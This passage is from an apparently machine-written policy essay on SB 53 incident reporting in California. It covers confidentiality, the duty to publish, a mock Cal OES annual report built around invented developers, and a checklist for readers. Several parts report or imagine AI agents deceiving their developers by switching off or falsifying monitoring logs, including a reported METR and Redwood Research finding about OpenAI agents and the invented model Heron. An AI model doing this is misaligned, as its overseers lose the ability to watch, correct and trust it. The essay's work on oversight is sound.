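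The effect depended on who could act on the news. In the 2017 draft, compliance improved where labor unions were strong but not where they were weaker. Johnson infers that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, such as demands for safer conditions or higher pay. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

### How far the workplace evidence applies to AI

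OSHA's press releases described violations that its own inspectors had found, so employers couldn't avoid publicity by keeping quiet. Under SB 53, Cal OES depends on companies to report their own incidents. If it named every company that filed a report, a developer could avoid the publicity either by preventing incidents or by not reporting them. Johnson's study is strong evidence that publicity can improve safety, but it doesn't show which a developer would choose.

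The number of companies is also very different. OSHA and the state agencies inspect less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces each year, and many managers may not have known how likely a penalty was until they read about a neighbor's. The few frontier developers already follow each other closely, so they would learn less from a press release. But a story about one of them would be national news and could reach far more customers and investors than a local newspaper story about a poultry plant.

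It is less clear whether AI companies' employees could play the part unions played in Johnson's study. Some are willing to speak up. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety. Skilled researchers can also find other jobs, which gives them some bargaining power. Social media might spread the news where local papers no longer can, although Johnson told the American Economic Association that this was a question for future research.

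OSHA also publicized only the worst cases, since about 99% of inspections ended in penalties below the cutoff. The study therefore supports naming companies with serious, proven violations more than naming every company that files a report. For AI, the most useful violation to publicize would probably be concealing an incident, because developers would then risk more publicity by staying silent than by reporting.

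SB 53 already allows a company that conceals incidents to be named publicly. The anonymity requirement covers the yearly reports, but the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a civil penalty, and a lawsuit would ordinarily name the company. Concealed incidents are hard to find, however. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, as ARI pointed out, so developers may not expect to be caught.

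### Letting officials see the full reports

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that the public doesn't need the details because officials have them. Section 22757.13(e) in CounselStack's copy of the Act also lets the state forward individual incident reports to legislators and federal agencies.

Confidential reports are a safeguard even when the public sees only a total. Officials can see all six incidents at Larkspur, investigate the company, and check its safety claims against its filings. Legislators can read about actual failures before they change the law.

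However, sharing is optional. The Act sets no deadline for sharing a report and doesn't require Cal OES to publish how often it has shared one. Legislators may not know there are reports to ask for. Even Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who could lawfully receive these reports, found it unclear in August whether companies were complying.

Sharing a report could also make it easier for the public to obtain. The Act exempts the filings from California's Public Records Act, but a federal agency's copy would presumably come under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The developer might then have to argue that the report contained confidential business information, as Tesla did with its crash data. Subdivision (e) also doesn't require legislators to keep reports secret. Cal OES may therefore be reluctant to share the most sensitive reports, which could be the ones legislators most need to see.

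Outsiders can't request reports under this clause. A journalist who hears about an incident at Larkspur can't check whether Larkspur reported it, so can't tell readers whether the company may have broken the law. Since ARI expects enforcement to rely partly on the media, this makes the law harder to enforce. A customer choosing between Larkspur and Bramble, another of the invented developers, can't find out which one has had incidents, so can't reward the safer one.

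A published total doesn't give researchers enough detail to question officials' judgments. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. After that decision, in late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This finding bears on whether the agents deceived their developer, one of the conditions for reporting that had seemed doubtful in July. Outsiders can now ask whether Cal OES would still reach the same conclusion. If the break-in had appeared only in a confidential filing, nobody outside government could have raised the question.

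Voluntary disclosure doesn't fully solve this problem, because the company decides what investigators can examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

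Rival developers have the most practical use for the details in the reports, since their own models may have the same weaknesses. GovAI recommends that reporting rules ensure lessons reach the whole industry. Officials who receive the full reports can achieve this only if they know enough about the technology to see which details matter and then pass the lessons on.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests an intermediate approach, in which a report's level of detail depends on whether it is for the public, researchers who need to reproduce an incident, or a court. SB 53 doesn't create a separate level of access for researchers. If a university team wanted to test whether other models would falsify logs as Heron did, it would have to get the details from Larkspur.

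## Drafting an annual report and checking one

Cal OES can't show outsiders the filings, but it can explain how it got from the filings to a published total. It will have few people for this work. The Governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gave Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Attorney General's department was to get eight positions and $2.2 million. The agenda says Cal OES's money is for the reporting portal and doesn't mention the annual report. Two people could still follow the procedure described here if developers send only a dozen or so filings.

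Regulators should start by deciding who the report is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes the policy goal one of the seven dimensions of its framework. Legislators considering a change to the law need figures they can compare from year to year, while engineers need lessons they can apply to their own systems. A report of two or three pages can include both.

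### From filings to a draft

SB 53's yearly report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed "since the preceding report". The first report has no predecessor, so its period presumably starts on 1 January 2026, when the Act took effect. Later reports could miss incidents if their periods start on the previous report's publication date. For example, if Cal OES stops counting on 30 November and publishes on 1 January, an incident it reviewed on 10 December would appear in neither report. Each period should therefore start the day after the previous cut-off, and each report should state when its period starts and ends.

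Shortly before the cut-off, Cal OES could ask all the frontier developers it knows of, including those that have filed nothing, to confirm that their filings are complete. The Act doesn't require them to answer, but asking would take only a handful of emails. Readers could then distinguish developers that said they had no incidents to report from those that said nothing, which they can no longer do with NHTSA's crash data. A developer that knowingly gave a false answer might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

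The drafter then has to list the incidents, with one row for each event, and attach the original filing, any amendments, and any reports from the public about the same event. If Larkspur, the invented developer, files in March and corrects the filing in August, Cal OES should count one incident. Cal OES also needs to write a rule for counting repeated failures before the filings arrive. One sensible rule would be to count a single fault in a single model as one incident, and to record separately how often it happened before the developer fixed it.

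Some amendments will remove an event altogether. A good way to report these is to count them, as another state inventory does. Each year, California agencies must say whether they use "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes important decisions about people's lives. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) records that six agencies reported such systems for 2025, then amended their answers after deciding that the systems didn't meet the legal definition. The count shows readers how many agencies misjudged the definition at first.

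Next, two officials should classify the events by separately recording which of the legal conditions each one meets, then settle any disagreements. Some events will fit more than one category. If thieves steal a model's weights and use them to make a weapon that kills 60 people, the theft has caused death and a catastrophic risk has materialized. Cal OES should count this event once, in whichever category its rules give priority. It should also record why it rejects events. Otherwise, a new official could interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently the following year, and the total would change for that reason alone.

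Cal OES should then test the draft for disclosure risk against the standard of anonymity it chose before it saw the incidents. A colleague who hasn't read the filings could spend an hour trying to identify the companies using the draft and a search engine. Cal OES should remove any figure or phrase that helps identify them, or make it vaguer.

The drafter should only then write the findings, and follow them with a note on what Cal OES withheld and why. The one-page summary for legislators should include the number of filings and the number of developers covered, as well as the total.

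Finally, the drafter should plan for mistakes. Developers can amend their filings at any time, so some published totals will turn out to be wrong. Cal OES could correct small errors in the next yearly report. For serious errors, it could immediately post a dated correction and send it to the Legislature. Nothing in the Act appears to prevent either.

### A mock report

Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers. Cal OES publishes it on 1 January 2028.

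> **Critical safety incidents reviewed from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027**
>
> Cal OES reviewed seven critical safety incidents from at least three developers in this period. Cal OES knows of six frontier developers. In November it asked each to confirm that its filings were complete, and five did. No developer used a federal reporting route.

| | From developers | From the public |
|---|---|---|
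| Pending from the preceding period | 2 | 0 |
| Documents received | 14 | 41 |
| Amendments and duplicates | 4 | 5 |
| Separate reports to consider | 12 | 36 |
| Reviewed | 10 | 9 |
| Found to qualify | 7 | 1 (also reported by a developer) |
| Found not to qualify | 3 | 8 |
| Still pending | 2 | 0 |
| Not selected for review | Does not apply | 27 |

> In four of the seven incidents, a model deceived its developer. The other three caused death, injury or other serious harm. Between one and four of the seven were associated with internal use. In several of the deception incidents, a model doing routine work switched off or falsified the logs that its developer used to monitor it. The developers found out by comparing these logs with records on separate systems. Cal OES recommends that every developer keep a copy of its monitoring logs where its models cannot change them. Cal OES asked developers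 for more information about eight filings and received it for six. It warned all six known developers about one weakness, and sent incident reports to other government bodies on three occasions. Cal OES counts each incident once, in the period in which it completes its review. It gives a range for internal use, and leaves out dates and the separate kinds of harm, because these details could help readers identify a developer. To protect developers' cybersecurity, it does not describe how the models changed the logs. It withheld nothing as a trade secret. The preceding report gave a total of five incidents, but new information showed that one did not qualify, so the corrected total is four. Cal OES used the same definitions in both periods. The rise from four to seven could easily be due to chance.

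### What weaker versions would leave out

Cal OES could satisfy SB 53 with much less, even a single line reading "Critical safety incidents reviewed: 7".

| In the mock report | Weaker version | What readers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filings received, reviewed, rejected and pending | A bare total | Whether Cal OES rejects many filings or has a backlog |
| Six known developers, five of which confirmed their filings | No statement of coverage | Whether a silent company had no incidents or simply didn't answer |
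| Two broad categories | No categories | Whether anyone was hurt |
| A range for internal use | No mention of internal use | Whether any of the incidents involved it |
| An account and a recommendation | "Cal OES continues to monitor developments" | Anything an engineer could act on |
| A reason for each kind of omission | "Cal OES withheld information as required by law" | What sort of material is missing |
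| A corrected earlier total | The old total, left alone | Part of the real increase, which was from four to seven rather than five to seven |

Cal OES can publish the categories only because the invented incidents in each one came from enough companies. Larkspur had two deception incidents and one harmful incident, Bramble had one of each, Campion had one deception incident, and Sorrel had one harmful incident. Each category therefore includes three developers, the usual minimum. Without Sorrel's incident, Cal OES would have had to consider dropping the categories and publishing only a total of six incidents.

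Three internal-use incidents came from only two developers, so the mock report gives a range. Cal OES should fix its ranges in advance, for example at zero, one to four, five to nine, and ten or more. If it drew a new range around each number, readers might guess that the true figure was in the middle.

Explaining why a range was used can also reveal confidential information. If Cal OES wrote in the methods note that it had used a range because fewer than three developers reported internal-use incidents, readers would learn that only one or two had. The note therefore gives the kind of detail being protected and the reason for protecting it, but not the result of the test. This is still much more informative than a reference to legal requirements.

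The account of the falsified logs combines several incidents because a description of only Larkspur's model, Heron, would be easier to trace and harder to reconcile with the word "aggregated".

### If the total is zero

Cal OES may have no qualifying incidents to report for 2026. In that case the worst sentence it could publish would be "No critical safety incidents occurred in 2026", because it can't know that. A better version, again with invented numbers, would be:

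> Cal OES reviewed all three filings it received from developers. None met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Five of the six frontier developers known to Cal OES confirmed that they had nothing else to report.

The report could also explain why the best-known event below the threshold, the Hugging Face break-in, didn't qualify. As Pho reported, the state has already said publicly that it wasn't a *critical safety incident*. SB 53 requires anonymity for information about such incidents, so Cal OES could arguably name the break-in and say which condition was missing, as long as the agency used public information and not a confidential filing. Legislators could then decide whether the threshold is in the right place.

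### What current law appears to allow

The table gives readings of SB 53, not settled law.

| Option | Possible now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges instead of exact numbers | Yes | A range is aggregated information, and the Act doesn't require exact counts |
| A methods note | Yes | The Act doesn't limit the report to incident data |
| Numbers of filings received, rejected and pending | Probably | They mostly describe Cal OES's own work |
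| An anonymized account of several incidents | Probably | It is both anonymized and aggregated |
| An anonymized account of one incident | Doubtful | It isn't obviously aggregated, even beside a table of totals |
| The number of internal-use summaries received | Probably | The need-to-know rule seems to protect their contents, not their number |
| Naming a company that consents | Perhaps, in a separate notice | The anonymity requirement covers the yearly report, and consent probably doesn't remove it |
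| Compulsory release of incidents by company | No | It would contradict "anonymized" |
| A duty to summarize internal-use filings | No | Only the Legislature can impose one |
| Routine publication of full filings after a delay | Probably not | The Act gives the filings' secrecy no end date |

If Campion wanted credit for reporting an incident promptly, Cal OES could name the company in a short online notice, separate from the yearly report, once Campion approved the text. Cal OES would first have to check that the notice didn't make the other figures in the report easier to trace. The public-records exemption lets Cal OES refuse requests for the filing, but doesn't expressly forbid it to discuss the filing with the company's permission.

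Delayed publication is the hardest case to decide. SB 53 uses the word "confidentially" for the mechanism that receives internal-use summaries but not for the one that receives incident reports, so one could argue that Cal OES is free to publish old incident reports if releasing them would no longer endanger anyone. However, Cal OES tells developers and the public on its portal page that they can submit both summaries and incident reports confidentially, and the Legislature justified keeping both secret. A developer that had relied on Cal OES's promise would have good reason to object. It would be much safer for the Legislature to set a schedule for publication.

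An amendment could, for example, require Cal OES to publish each incident report after three years, with redactions for weaknesses that still exist. Outsiders could then check whether Cal OES had classified incidents sensibly and whether a company's past safety claims were true. Most of the security reasons for secrecy would no longer apply by then, though publication could still hurt the company's reputation. The main risk is that developers would write even shorter statements if they knew the public would eventually read them. The Legislature could reduce that risk by requiring each report to include more details, such as the incident's cause and how it was fixed.

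Requiring the release of information that identifies each company would be a bigger change. The Legislature would have to remove the anonymity requirement and, if it followed NHTSA's approach, list the fields that a company could ask to withhold. Requiring a summary of the internal-use filings would be simpler. At first, the summary could give the number of companies that submitted filings and the kinds of risk they had assessed, while keeping their conclusions confidential.

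In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight of developers. The oversight could help Cal OES find incidents that companies missed or left out. None of the listed recommendations concerns the annual public report, so a bill that followed them exactly could give Cal OES far more information without giving the public any more.

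### A checklist for readers

| What to look for | Sign of failure | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The report doesn't say how many developers could have filed, or whether any used a federal route | A low total may leave out whole companies |
| The meaning of "none" | Cal OES reports no incidents but doesn't say how many filings it received | It may have received nothing, or rejected everything |
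| Period | The dates leave a gap after the preceding report, or are missing | Some incidents may never appear |
| Backlog | The report gives no number for pending filings | A slow year for reviews can look like a safe year |
| Categories | They differ from last year's and Cal OES doesn't explain why | A trend may come only from relabeling |
| Omissions | The reasons are boilerplate, such as a list of the Act's four exclusions | Readers can't tell what Cal OES cut, or whether it cut too much |
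| Corrections | Earlier totals never change, and the report doesn't mention amendments | Cal OES may not be updating its records |
| Action | The report contains no recommendations, warnings or follow-up | The filings may be having no effect |

The number of filings received is probably the best place to start, because it is easy to publish and reveals little confidential information. Changing the categories is excusable, since Cal OES may need to merge two of them in a year when few companies file, but it should tell readers about the change.

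Readers can check separately whether the report arrived on time. The state's online register must give the date the agency filed it, under a law reproduced on FindLaw. The Assembly's clerk also logs reports as they come in. For example, the California Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2025) lists a report on tobacco-related disease research that went to the committees on higher education, health and the budget. A similar entry for the AI report would show readers which legislators to ask about it.

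Cal OES has been late with other reports. A California legislative analysis of a 2026 bill found that the agency was still working on 23 reviews of its responses to emergencies, some dating from 2017. Assemblymember Rhodesia Ransom, who chairs the committee on emergency management, told LAist that the review of the 2018 Camp Fire came out about seven years after that fire, and ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires started. Cal OES replied that it was committed to streamlining its work while keeping rigorous standards. A summary of a few AI filings should be much quicker to write than a study of a wildfire, so a long delay would be harder to excuse.

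Late reports also weaken oversight. Governing quoted the legislative analyst Helen Kerstein as saying at a 2023 hearing that it is difficult to hold an effective oversight hearing without the reporting.

### Trying the checklist on a real report

California did not appear to have published its first AI incident report by early December 2026, so readers can't yet apply the checklist to it. The state's inventories of high-risk automated systems are a useful test of the checklist, because they also depend on organizations judging whether their own systems meet a legal definition.

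The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) covered 2024. State officials said they used no high-risk automated decision systems. *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* (2026), by Khari Johnson of the news organization CalMatters, called this startling given what the public already knew. CalMatters pointed out at the time that the prison system had reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The state's employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 Californians in late 2020, according to the local news site Stocktonia (2026).

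The next inventory listed six systems in use, up from zero. One was COMPAS, which the prison system had used for at least a decade to score how likely inmates were to reoffend. The Department of Technology linked the increase to a change in how it evaluated agencies' answers. A reader who compared only the totals might have thought that the state had just started using high-risk software.

The 2025 inventory does fairly well on the checklist's standard for corrections. It gives the number of agencies that changed their answers, and the department explains the increase so that readers won't mistake better counting for a trend. The zero for 2024 is the more important warning for Cal OES. The agencies had no rival companies to worry about and the software was already in the news, yet their answers produced the wrong total until the department examined them differently. If Cal OES reports zero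 for 2026, readers should ask whether it questioned any developers or only counted what they sent.
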